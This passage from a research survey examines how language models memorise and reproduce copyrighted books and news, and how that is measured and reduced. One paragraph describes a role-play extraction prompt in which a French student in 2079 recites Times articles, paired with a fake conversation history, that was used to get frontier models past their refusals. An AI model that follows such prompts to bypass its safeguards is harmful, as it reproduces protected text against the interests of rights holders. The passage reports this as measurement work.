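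However, a retelling with new names might score close to zero, even if everything else stayed the same. The paper doesn't test this. *Fifty Shades of Grey* began as fan fiction about the *Twilight* vampire novels. According to *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), its author removed the *Twilight* references, including the characters' names, before publication. *FicSim* (2025), which presents a dataset for comparing long stories, notes that many other fan works have become commercial books with minimal edits of this kind. A chatbot can make the same changes in seconds.

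A model can sometimes recognise a novel after many of its names are changed. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a model that summarised a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names replaced. The model turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, although the villain had a different name in that version. The phrase is a strong clue, so this is only weak evidence that a model can recognise a novel by its events.

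Matching by name also produces false alarms. The *Mockingbird* list includes Tom, Jack, Bob and Arthur, so a story about four brothers with those names would count as character copying. The list also has separate entries for Arthur and Boo, although both refer to Arthur "Boo" Radley. Models also tend to reuse certain names. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that current models keep writing about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, although the name is uncommon in training data. A match with the Elias of a particular novel would therefore be very weak evidence of copying.

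### Characters that arrive through other works

Even a clear match with a novel doesn't show that the novel was in the model's training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that a model can learn elements of a work from related works.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that the image generator CommonCanvas can draw the cartoon character SpongeBob's yellow skin, two front teeth, white shirt and tie. Its developers trained it only on openly licensed photographs and used no copyrighted images of him, but some of the photographs probably happened to contain features of the character.

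Written fiction offers far more material of this sort. The *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, by a user called nyuuzyou, describes about 12.6 million works copied from a fan fiction archive. The collection was on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, until the site disabled it in response to a takedown notice. A company could easily have trained a model on the collection, though this isn't evidence that any did. A model could learn a novel's characters from fan fiction alone.

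CopyBench is especially prone to this problem because its lists come from study guides, so they contain the events that online summaries, reviews and school essays repeat. The trial story in the table, which refers to "the novel", reads more like a loose retelling of a study guide than like Harper Lee's own text. The rates are therefore evidence that the models have learned the plots of these books, but much weaker evidence that they memorised the books themselves.

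### Newer measures

Later papers used event and character overlap for different purposes. *ISACL* (2025) reused CopyBench's story requests to predict copying from a model's internal calculations, and found non-literal copying harder to predict than literal copying. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reused the character test, but noted that such overlap is usually not a concern in news, where the events are facts. *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025) treated overlap with a named novel as success, because the aim was to imitate its author. The best imitations matched an average of 1.4 of a novel's roughly four characters and 1.2 of its roughly five events.

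A measure that ignored names would catch renamed retellings. Hatzel and colleagues, who ran the contest on similar plots, left names and settings out of their definition and asked annotators to consider the course of action, the outcomes and the abstract theme. Annotators struggled to apply this definition consistently. Their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the organisers had kept only difficult cases. Systems that judged plots better also tended to be better at grouping stories by genre (the correlation was 0.67). Stock plots are therefore still a problem, since two detective stories can score as similar simply because they share a genre.

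In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) tried to score borrowing and stock material separately. Their framework, PSALM, has ten tests modelled on EU copyright law. Six score how closely a text resembles a source in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and fictional world. The other four check for possible excuses: parody, pastiche, quotation, and scènes à faire, the legal term for stock elements that a genre dictates.

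In each test, a language model (GPT-5 nano) reads both texts and answers several narrower questions. For plot, these cover the chain of events, overall structure, conflicts, twists, handling of time, and how the threads come together. The model then weighs its answers and chooses one of five verdicts, scored 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The chain of events and the structure count most. For characters, distinctive traits, development and relationships count most, and a general role such as "mentor" counts least. In principle, a copy of Atticus Finch under another name would still score high, while two characters who are both wise old lawyers but share nothing else would score low.

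Scharrenberg and Sun tested PSALM by giving Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, extra training on about 500 excerpts from pre-1900 Dutch literature, translated into modern Dutch and English. On one part of the English data, the average score for characters, plot, scenes and world rose from 0.21 to 0.99. They read this as evidence that the model had absorbed narrative patterns as well as wording.

The experiment can't show that, because the average score for matching wording on the same data rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and a model that recites a passage word for word also repeats its plot. The requests also differed. After the extra training, the model got requests from that training, which mentioned characters, settings or events, while the original model got more general ones.

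Scharrenberg and Sun later trained the models to forget some of the works. The models stopped producing exact copies of those works, but their scores for characters, plot, scenes and world stayed between about 0.15 and 0.35. The English model had started at 0.21, so the books may account for little of its remaining score. The Dutch model had started at 0.04, so it may have kept something from them.

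The researchers also checked PSALM on 50 pairs of texts written to represent known degrees of similarity. Every test came within 0.1 of the intended score at least 92% of the time, but the character test, which would matter most for catching a renamed Atticus, was one of the two least accurate. The researchers designed the pairs themselves, and they acknowledge that the results establish consistency, not agreement with a lawyer or a court. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that benchmark scores can tell developers where to reduce risk but cannot determine infringement.

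## Telling memory from coincidence, prompt and web search

A detector can show that a model's output resembles an existing text. To conclude that the model recycled that text from memory, one has to accept five premises:

1. The text, or a near-copy of it, was in the model's training data.
2. The match is too long or too specific to be chance.
3. The prompt did not supply the matching material.
4. No search tool fetched the text while the model was writing.
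5. Without that text in its training data, the model would not have written the passage.

GPT-3's lacrosse story meets most of these criteria but not the last. Every report of the trial named the killer, so GPT-3 would have learned the name even if any one report had been missing from its training data. It retained facts about the case, but the story can't establish that it memorized a particular article.

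### Could the model have seen the text?

Researchers can search the training data of an open model such as OLMo 2, but for most commercial chatbots they can only compare a text's publication date with the date the model's training ended. A text that appeared after training ended can't be in the model's weights, although new texts often contain passages from older ones. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a *Hunger Games* novel that came out after Llama 3.1's training, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so a model could complete parts of the novel from memory of the poem. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues removed such quotations before using the novel as an example of unseen text. They also treat a passage as seen if the training data held a near-copy, because a model can learn an article from a reprint.

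When a company keeps its training data secret, a match between its model's output and an existing text can be evidence that the model was trained on that text. If the model is far more likely to produce a passage than similar passages that were not in its training data, and nothing in the prompt explains the difference, it must have been trained on the passage. This inference is only as strong as the evidence that the match is not a coincidence.

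### Matching text the model never saw

Some text is so predictable that any good model will produce it. To measure how much, Cooper and colleagues run the same test on passages from the training data and on similar passages that the model can't have seen. Success on the unseen passages can't come from memory, so it gives a baseline for predictability.

OLMo 2 32B was tested on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when its training data ended, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. The model got 50 tokens of each passage and continued the text with its most likely next tokens.

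| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Seen passages reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-alarm rate, based on the unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Seen passages memorised, after allowing for false alarms | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The false-alarm rate is the number of unseen endings the model reproduced, plus one as a precaution, divided by 5,001, so a single match gives 0.04%. The model reproduced unseen 10-token endings about 24% as often as seen ones. A study that tested only seen passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% match rate to memory, though predictability could explain about a quarter of it. Ten tokens is seven or eight words, about the length of the shortest matches that some studies of copying count. At 50 tokens the model reproduced one of the 5,000 unseen endings, and that passage turned out to be in the training data.

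The same comparison can be used to judge a single passage. The passage's score is the probability that the model gives its true ending. Then:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unseen passages)

If none of the 5,000 unseen passages scores as high as the passage being tested, p is 1 ÷ 5,001, or about 0.02%. If 49 do, p is about 1%. A low p means that unseen text is rarely this easy for the model to predict.

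The last row of the table uses this method, with the false-alarm rate fixed at about 0.1% for both lengths, and the two lengths rank in the opposite order from the first row. Some unseen 10-token endings were so predictable that a seen one needed a probability above 95% to count as memorised. A 50-token ending needed a probability of only about one in 110,000. Models reproduce longer endings word for word less often, but an exact match is much better evidence of memorisation.

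For whole books, Cooper and colleagues paired each title in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with a later book by the same author. They counted a stretch of 50 tokens as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any stretch of the later book's own prose. The model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. No stretch in the later books had a probability above about 10⁻²¹, or one in a billion trillion. So if a chatbot reproduces 50 tokens of a novelist's ordinary prose exactly, chance is not a plausible explanation.

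Memory is harder to tell from coincidence in news, because news formulas are far more predictable than a novelist's prose. The baseline for a news report therefore has to come from other news reports. A search of the whole web compares the output with trillions of words, so a stock phrase has many more chances to match than in a test on one chosen passage. Some texts have no good counterpart to use as a baseline. Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody can test a model on a new Sherlock Holmes story by Arthur Conan Doyle.

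### Twenty known events and twenty new ones

Aerni and colleagues made a similar comparison for news. They asked models for articles about 20 real events from before the models' training ended and 20 from afterwards. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events, and they concluded that memory of the training data significantly influences overlap.

However, their reference corpus ends in March 2022. Their examples of known events date from 2015 to 2018 and include Hurricane Harvey and the 2018 American midterm elections. Their examples of unseen events date from 2024. The corpus therefore holds many reports of the known events and none of the unseen ones.

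A model can't copy reports of events it never saw, but its articles about those events also lack ordinary coincidental matches with old reports. Anyone who writes accurately about Hurricane Harvey will mention landfall near Rockport on a Friday in August 2017, and some of those phrases will match old reports. An equally accurate article about a 2024 event has no old reports to match. Human reporters with no memorised text would probably also match old reports more often when writing about the older event.

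The prompts differed as well. One known-event prompt was "Write a news article about the 2018 U.S. midterm elections". The example prompts for unseen events called for a "(fictional)" article, which invites made-up names and quotations that match no existing text. Each model wrote several articles per prompt, but the result still rests on 20 events of each kind.

The individual matches are better evidence of memory than the doubling. Writing about the first detection of gravitational waves, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced 401 consecutive characters of existing text, far too long for a coincidence. GPT-4 Turbo quoted a National Weather Service tweet about Hurricane Harvey and kept its ampersands, as in "unprecedented & all impacts are unknown", where a model that had learned only the substance of the warning would have written "and".

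In a fairer test, people would write about the same 40 events. If the overlap in their texts also doubled for the older events, the corpus would be the cause.

### Material from the prompt

An earlier study counted a text as memorised if researchers could find a prompt, shorter than the text, that made the model produce it. The study found such a prompt for a much-quoted line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama 2 13B and also got the Gretzky line. They then tried a sentence of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained, and the procedure worked just as well. The search had presumably put enough of Brunson's sentence into the prompt for the model to produce it. This method therefore can't show that Llama 2 memorised the Gretzky line, although the model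 may well have done so.

Comparing matched sets of seen and unseen passages reveals when a prompt is giving the answer away, even if nobody knows how. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages it had seen in training and 3,000 it had not. It repeated both sets at the same rate, so its success was not evidence of memory.

Subtracting words shared with the prompt, as Aerni and colleagues did, is simpler but doesn't account for facts the user supplied. A matched comparison could account for them in retold news. Researchers could give a model the opening sentences of reports from before and after its training, and count how many hard-to-guess details it gets right in each group. Its correct details about the later events would show how much the openings give away.

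### Pages from a search tool

Many chatbots can now search the web while they answer. The program puts the pages it finds into the model's context alongside the user's request, and the model can copy from them as easily as from a passage the user pasted in. A researcher who runs an open model on their own computer knows it has no search tool, but someone using a chatbot or writing assistant may not know whether it has one.

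A record of a web search doesn't rule out memory either. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested three open chatbots on 50,000 passages of web text from a public training collection. They measured the probability of the 32 tokens following each passage's opening in three conditions: with the opening alone, with a related document placed before it, and with an irrelevant document placed before it. A passage counted as extractable if that probability was above about one in nine million, or roughly 61% per token.

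Most passages that were extractable from the opening alone stayed extractable when either document was placed before it, especially when the opening was long. The extra document mainly affected borderline cases, pushing some below the threshold and a smaller number above it. A chatbot can therefore read a web page and still recite something it memorised in training.

The experiment doesn't cover the hardest case, where the retrieved page is the text that the output matches. The documents came from Wikipedia, medical abstracts and a question-and-answer site, not from the passages' own sources. If a model has both memorised an article and just read it, you can't tell from the output alone which copy it used.

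### Training with and without the text

The most direct way to find out whether a model needed a text is to train it again without that text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this into a measure. For a document x:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly, given the real text before each one. If models trained on the Ostrey barge report predict 70% of its tokens correctly and models not trained on it predict 40%, the report's score is the difference, 0.30. A report full of stock phrases would score close to zero, because both groups would predict it well.

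For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any one document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from the other 300 or so, so they could score every document with the same 400 models. A single pair of models would have been too noisy, and retraining for every document would have taken far too much computation.

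In RealNews, one of the collections, the highest scores went to odd texts, such as tables, recipes and an announcement in capital letters. News reports of specific events came next. An article about a Texas student whose school had lifted his suspension scored 0.28, while automatically written notices about stock options, which differ only in the company and the figures, scored about 0.04. Individual reports of events therefore have a measurable effect on a model, at least on a small one trained on the same data 60 times. Developers of large models repeat their data far less.

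The measure tends to miss the news stories that models are most likely to copy. Among the roughly 38,000 articles with near-duplicates in the collection, scores tended to fall as the number of duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). If ten outlets carry the same agency story, a model that trained without one copy has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.75⁹) of having trained on at least one of the other nine. The score is then low even though the model may have memorized the story. To test whether a model depends on the story, researchers would have to remove every copy from the training data and, for a retold event, every report of it.

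A second measure traces influence from one document to another:

influence of x on y = average accuracy on y of models trained with x − average accuracy on y of models trained without x

The table shows how a training article's influence changed with its resemblance to a news article the models had not trained on.

| Relation between the two articles | Subject | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text at a second address | Archaeologists in an Israeli cave | 0.38 |
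| Almost identical report on another site | A book by Pope Benedict XVI | 0.12 |
| Same match, slightly different wording | An ice hockey game in Anaheim | 0.07 |
| Same event, one report much more detailed | A recall of Butterball turkey | 0.04 |

For most articles, no single training document had any noticeable influence. Zhang and colleagues also scored 24,576 articles generated by Grover, a news-writing model with 1.5 billion weights that was trained on RealNews. The strongest influences on these articles were about half as large as the strongest on real articles. The researchers may have missed some sources, because they examined only part of the collection Grover was trained on.

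Shared wording can explain the influence in all of these cases. Zhang and colleagues suspected that larger models would show strong influence between documents that share content but no wording, as soft plagiarism would require. They did not test this, and their own models had only about 112 million weights.

### Planting the text at random

Training 400 commercial models to settle one case is impractical. Wei and colleagues used a cheaper method with the Hubble models, which have one or eight billion weights. They chose at random how many copies of each passage to plant in the training data: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. Because the choice was random, the passages should be equally predictable apart from the effect of planting. If the model predicts the planted ones better, the planting is the cause. The researchers also trained twin models on the same data without any planted text.

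This avoids the problem of duplicates because the researchers knew how many copies of each passage were in the training data. They first deleted 7,540 training documents that matched their passages. As a stand-in for news, they planted passages from Wikipedia articles about events that happened after the rest of the data had been collected. To separate wording from meaning, they took pairs of sentences that had the same meaning but different wording and planted one of each pair, chosen at random. A model that learned only the meaning should favor neither sentence.

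The artificial biographies are the strongest evidence that memory can work without fixed wording, because the models could learn their facts from paraphrases alone. Wei and colleagues made up the people's details at random, so the models could only have learned them from the planted texts. A real news event has many sources, and the test asked for facts about a person, not for a story. But it shows that content can pass from training texts to output without matching wording, so a search for copied strings can't rule out memory.

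### A book review with another critic's phrases

Outside the laboratory, people usually have one suspicious text and a few statements about how it was written. On 6 January 2026 the *New York Times* published Alex Preston's review of *Watching Over Her*, a novel by Jean-Baptiste Andrea. In late March a reader told the paper that the review resembled Christobel Kent's review of the same book in the *Guardian* in August 2025. According to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* (2026), Preston admitted to using an AI tool. The paper added a note to the review and stopped commissioning him.

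FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review and accidentally plagiarizes* (2026) reprinted part of the *Guardian*'s own comparison, and IBTimes UK's *The New York Times Drops Freelancer After AI-Generated Book Review Copies Guardian* (2026) set out more of the wording:

| Kent in the *Guardian* | Preston in the *Times* |
|---|---|
| lazy Machiavellian Stefano | lazy, Machiavellian Stefano |
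| a song of love to a country of contradictions | a love song to a country of contradictions |
| an Italy where life is costume | an Italy where life is performance |
| circuses spring up on wasteland | circuses rise on wasteland |

None of these pairs shares 50 identical characters in a row, so they would add nothing to the overlap rate. Taken together, though, their similarities are far too specific to be chance.

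It is harder to establish whether the prompt supplied Kent's phrases. Preston's fullest account is in an email to Sam Leith, the *Spectator*'s literary editor, who reports it in *Why LLMs Ruin Everything*. Preston says his draft was too short and he asked the tool to "expand and smooth" it and to apply American spelling and the paper's house style. He says he checked the tidied ending without realising that the tool had "dropped in" Kent's language. If so, he didn't paste in her review. But the *Times*'s note also relies on what Preston told the paper, so all the press reports depend on his account. Leith briefly wondered whether the AI story was a cover for ordinary plagiarism, but rejected the idea because he thought nobody sane would expect to copy the *Guardian* in the *New York Times* unnoticed.

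The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied* states that the tool went online and took the passages. Its only evidence is that some sentences are nearly identical, which could also happen if the tool had memorised the text. UnHerd names the tool as ChatGPT without giving a reason, while Preston told TheWrap only that it was an "A.I. editing tool". Even if the tool was ChatGPT, that wouldn't settle much, since ChatGPT can both search the web and recite from memory.

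The dates are more useful, because the phrases could have come from the weights only if the model's training data included an article from August 2025. Leith notes that critics usually file a few weeks before publication, so the model also had to be released by about December, which is a tight schedule. It would also have had to memorise a single newspaper review that probably had few copies on the web, and models rarely memorise text that appears only a few times in their training data. A search tool needed only to look up the novel and find one of its few reviews in English. Leith suspects that the phrases came through almost unchanged because there were so few other reviews to blend them with.

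A web search is therefore the much more likely explanation, but none of these reports establishes it. A record of the session would show whether the tool opened Kent's review. Without that record, someone who knew the exact model could switch off its search tool, give it the openings of Kent's sentences, and test whether it completes them better than sentences from a review published after its training. Either way, the phrases clearly depend on Kent's review, since the tool would hardly have written about circuses on wasteland if she hadn't done so first, but nobody has shown that any model memorised it.

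## Whether larger models copy more

Experiments have found that models rarely memorise a text with few copies in their training data, but these experiments mostly used small models, and commercial chatbots run on much larger ones. If larger models copy more, the experiments understate how much these chatbots can recite. A model's size is its number of weights, which developers often put in its name. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has about 70 billion.

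### Early evidence from books and web text

Karamolegkou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models*, compared six families of models on best-selling books published between 1930 and 2010. They gave open models the first 50 tokens of a book to continue, and asked GPT-3.5 and Claude direct questions, such as what is on the first page of a named book. They scored each output by the length, in words, of the longest common subsequence it shared with the book. Among the open models, the score rose almost linearly with size. Models with fewer than 60 billion weights averaged under 50 words, while GPT-3.5 and Claude averaged more.

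The study included no books that the models could not have seen, which Cooper and colleagues criticise. Because this score allows gaps, some of the 50 words probably match by chance, and longer or more fluent output could raise the score even if the model had memorised no more text.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, isolated the effect of size better. They used eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, whose developers had trained all of them on the Pile, a public collection of 334 billion tokens. Each model wrote 500 documents of 1,000 tokens without a prompt. For every token in the output, a program found the longest run ending there that also occurred in the Pile. Then:

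average match = sum of the longest runs ending at each token ÷ number of tokens

Their example uses letters instead of tokens. If the training text is "hello" and "world" and the output is "lloyd", the longest matching runs ending at each letter of the output have lengths 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, so the average match is 7 ÷ 5, or 1.4.

The average match rose from 4.18 tokens for the smallest Pythia model to 6.19 for the largest, a little under one extra token for each tenfold increase in size.

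Merrill and colleagues needed a human baseline to judge these figures. The usual choice is validation text, which developers hold back from the collection they train on. On the same measure, the validation text averaged 29.94 tokens, far above any of the models, because the Pile contains many duplicates. A quarter of the held-back documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% appeared there in full. Against this baseline, the models would have seemed much more original than people.

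They switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. These texts scored an average of 4.74 tokens. The three smallest models scored below this and the five largest above it. The small models may seem original only because they write poorly, since garbled sentences are unlikely to match anything.

However, temperature affected copying more than size did. Lowering the largest model's temperature to 0.5 raised its average match from 6.19 to 14.22, a much bigger change than the roughly 170-fold increase in size produced. Many of the strings the largest model copied were software licences and boilerplate code. One 64-token string, from Linux code, occurs about 213,000 times in the Pile.

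Larger models also do more of the looser kinds of copying. Larger versions of GPT-2 generally produced more plagiarised passages, including paraphrases, and Llama 3 70B borrowed events from novels about three times as often as Llama 3 8B.

### Newspaper articles and models above 100 billion weights

Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, tested much larger models on news, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. They used three sets of *New York Times* articles. The first contained 99 articles that the newspaper had listed in its lawsuit as copied by ChatGPT. The second contained 100 arbitrary articles from 2022 or earlier, which the models had probably seen. The third contained 90 articles from July 2024 onwards, after all the models' training had ended.

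Plain requests did not reproduce the long copies in the lawsuit, so the researchers tried three increasingly elaborate prompts. The most effective one asks the model to play a French student in 2079 who has a language model chip in his brain, has memorised every *Times* article of the 2020s and must recite one of them verbatim. A fake conversation history then shows the student already reciting the first 25 to 400 tokens of the real article.

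The researchers measured the longest run of identical characters. For the lawsuit articles, its length grew more than proportionally with model size and rose sharply above 100 billion weights. It grew roughly in proportion to model size for the arbitrary articles and stayed flat for the new articles. The flat result means that larger models were not simply better at guessing how a *Times* article continues.

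The shape of the curve is less certain than its direction. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of these models, and Freeman and colleagues give no source for the sizes they used. Some smaller models also misunderstood the role play and answered that they were ready instead of starting the article. These answers score low however much text the model has memorized, so part of the apparent growth in memorization may come from larger models being better at following unusual instructions.

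The copied runs were also short. The table shows GPT-4's averages with the 2079 prompt. Similarity of meaning compares the embeddings of the output and the real article, and the maximum score is 1. The last column is the share of articles that the researchers left out because GPT-4 refused or a filter blocked the answer.

| Articles | Longest identical run | Similarity of meaning | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
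| Named in the lawsuit | 69.5 characters | 0.67 | 69% |
| Arbitrary, 2022 or earlier | 30.9 characters | 0.61 | 4% |
| Published after training | 26.9 characters | 0.66 | 0% |

For ordinary older articles, GPT-4's longest matching run was only four characters longer than for articles it had never seen. Its versions of the older articles were also slightly less similar in meaning to the originals than its versions of the unseen articles were. This difference in meaning is well within the spread of the results, but it does not support the idea that a large model can retell any news story it was trained on.

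OpenAI's models copied the least of the four companies', although GPT-4 was probably among the largest models tested. Claude 3 Opus copied more from arbitrary articles than GPT-4 did even from the lawsuit articles. But the averages exclude more than two-thirds of GPT-4's lawsuit articles, presumably the ones it was reciting most accurately, so the ranking reflects how much copied text OpenAI let through rather than how much GPT-4 had memorised.

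### Equal size, unequal memory

Cooper and colleagues studied 200 books and avoided refusals and filters by reading probabilities directly from open models. They counted text as memorised if it fell within a 50-token passage that the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing exactly. The table shows how much of each of five books each of five models had memorised.

| Book | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V1 67B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Gemma 2 27B |
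|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hobbit* | 15.0% | 68.7% | 2.3% | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| *Ulysses* | 10.1% | 76.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | 15.0% | 72.7% | 4.4% | 33.9% | 4.3% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 71.8% | 88.8% | 23.7% | 26.9% | 33.6% |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 3.8% | 9.6% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The first four models are almost the same size, yet the share of *Ulysses* they had memorised ranges from under 1% to 76%. Gemma had memorised more of *The Great Gatsby* than DeepSeek or Qwen, which are more than twice as large. Some of these gaps may exist because a company never trained its model on the whole book. That can't explain the difference between the Llama models, because Meta trained both on Books3.

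Larger models memorised more on average. When Cooper and colleagues drew passages at random from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest memorisation rate, about 0.6%. But the average is a poor guide to any particular book. A slightly larger share of *Sandman Slim* was easy to extract from Pythia 12B than from Llama 3.1 70B, although both shares were tiny. For *Windfall*, the share fell from 3.3% in Llama 2 70B to 1.2% in Llama 3.1 70B.

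### Causes that grow alongside size

The most direct explanation for why larger models copy more is capacity. A small model has to use its weights for patterns that help with many texts, while a larger one has room for details that help with only one. The Pythia results support this because the models were trained on the same data. Capacity can't explain why two 70-billion-weight models from the same company copy such different amounts, so something else must also affect copying.

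One possibility is that Llama 3 was trained on the books more times. A second pass through the data has much the same effect as adding a second copy of every text. Meta also trained Llama 3 on books from both LibGen and Books3, so a popular novel may have appeared in several editions. Llama 3's training set was several times larger than Llama 2's, but that alone should have reduced memorisation. In the Hubble experiments, texts repeated the same number of times were memorised less strongly when the training set was larger.

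The change is clearest in the first *Harry Potter* book. The passages that Llama 1 65B had at least an even chance of reproducing covered 4.4% of the book, compared with 43% for Llama 3.1 70B. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*, which used an earlier version of the figures, suggests that Meta did little to prevent memorisation. That is possible, but the figures don't show how many copies of the book Meta trained on or what it removed from its training data.

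Training data can also matter more than size. Microsoft trained Phi 4, which has 14 billion weights, mostly on machine-written text and not on whole copyrighted books. It memorised no more of Books3 than models about half its size. Most of what Cooper and colleagues could extract from it was famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible.

Other factors change what a model writes but leave much of the memorised text in its weights. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests and to answer in a conversational style, and the chatbot version of Llama 3 70B copied novels' events much less often than the base model. *Memorization* (2025), a study of whole books in Llama models, notes that such training does not entirely remove memorised text, and that other researchers recovered some from GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further. Output filters don't change the weights.

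### Why accurate learning may require memory

Building large models that memorise nothing could make them less accurate. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues this mathematically for programs that learn to label examples, such as photographs of birds.

Photographs of birds have a long tail: a few kinds are common and a great many are rare. In a training set of n photographs, many kinds will appear only once. Some of these have a true frequency of about one in n, so they will probably turn up again, and remembering the label will help. Others are so rare that remembering them is useless. From a single photograph, the program can't tell which it has. The most accurate policy is therefore to memorise the labels of both. Feldman proves that:

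error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × number of once-seen examples the program mislabels

Here τ is the average increase in error from failing to learn one such example, and it depends on how much of the data lies in the tail. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only ones of their kind, and τ is about 0.47 ÷ 50,000. Mislabelling all of them would add about 8 percentage points to the error (8,500 × 0.47 ÷ 50,000). With ten possible labels, guessing would get a tenth of them right and so add about 7 points, on top of a lowest possible error of about 15%.

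Feldman adds that compressing a model, which limits what it can memorise, also reduces its accuracy, most of all for rare groups. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model combine them in cases it has never seen.

However, the theorem is about labels, and a language model writes sentences. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, finds it unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. In news, the nearest equivalent of a rare label is probably a fact, such as who owned the barge that hit the Ostrey footbridge. A model needs that fact, but not the reporter's sentence, to answer a question about the accident. If the argument applies to text, it gives more reason to expect retelling than copying.

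Feldman's argument concerns examples that appear once, so it can't explain why large models recite *Harry Potter*, one of the most repeated texts on the web, but mostly fail to recite obscure novels.

### Stored text and visible text

Lemley and Cooper warn against general statements about how much AI models memorise. The effect of model size is a good example of why, because measured memorisation depends on the test as well as the model. Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens at a time, but it could reproduce nearly 80% when given 800.

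When Karamolegkou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the opening of *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, it gave the real first sentence and then invented the rest. When asked for the second line, it wrote that the man had turned eighty-two. The novel mentions his eighty-second birthday there, but in different words. A search for copied strings would count that answer as a failure, although GPT-3.5 had clearly retained what the line was about.

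Outsiders can't directly compare size and copying in the commercial models of 2026, because the companies don't disclose the models' sizes or training data, or release the probabilities that the 200-book method needs. The best evidence about what such models store is still Ahmed and colleagues' extraction of nearly complete novels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Newer evidence about ordinary output shows no obvious relationship between size and copying. In Russell and colleagues' 2026 test of generated stories, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate of 13-word matches among five models, although it is presumably smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, since Google sells Flash as its faster, cheaper line.

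## Preventing copying, and why retelling survives

Ahmed and colleagues got nearly whole novels out of commercial chatbots, so memorised text can get past a developer's safeguards. Safeguards can still reduce how much of it reaches ordinary users, and what each one catches depends on what it compares.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Before training | Training documents with one another |
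| Training the model to rephrase or decline | After the main training | A preferred answer with a rejected one |
| MemFree decoding | Before each new token | The last few tokens with an index of known text |
| Checking the output | After the model has finished | The whole answer with an index of known text |
| Asking for original text | In the prompt | Nothing |

None of them compares events or characters.

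### Changing the data and the weights

Removing duplicates from the training data makes memorisation rarer, but it does not guarantee that the model will not memorise the remaining copy, as Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues point out in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one document can affect the model, does give a guarantee. But it produces worse models, and no leading large model used it when they wrote the paper.

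Neither kind of cleaning removes a story that fifty outlets reported in their own words, because those reports aren't duplicates. If a developer deleted them all, the model wouldn't learn about the event.

The weights can also be adjusted after the main training. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, gave a model the openings of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages it continued most faithfully. Another model paraphrased each one. Further training then increased this quantity for every pair:

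gain = log(new ÷ old probability of the paraphrase) − log(new ÷ old probability of the original)

The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B. A passage counts as copied if the output contains more than half of the true continuation's words in the right order.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Book passages copied | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| Web passages copied | 33.4% | 21.6% |
| 11-token runs in creative writing that also occur in the Pile | 17.3% | 12.9% |
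| Famous books and poems quoted correctly on request | 26.5% | 1.5% |

The last row shows that the training also made the model worse at quoting on request, because the model uses the same memory to recite a poem as to copy one by accident. A second version added a switch to the prompt that allowed or forbade copying. With copying allowed, a chatbot called Tulu 3 8B quoted about as well as before (27.5% against 28.0%). With copying forbidden, it copied web passages 7.6% of the time instead of 19.9%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 78.2 to 71.9.

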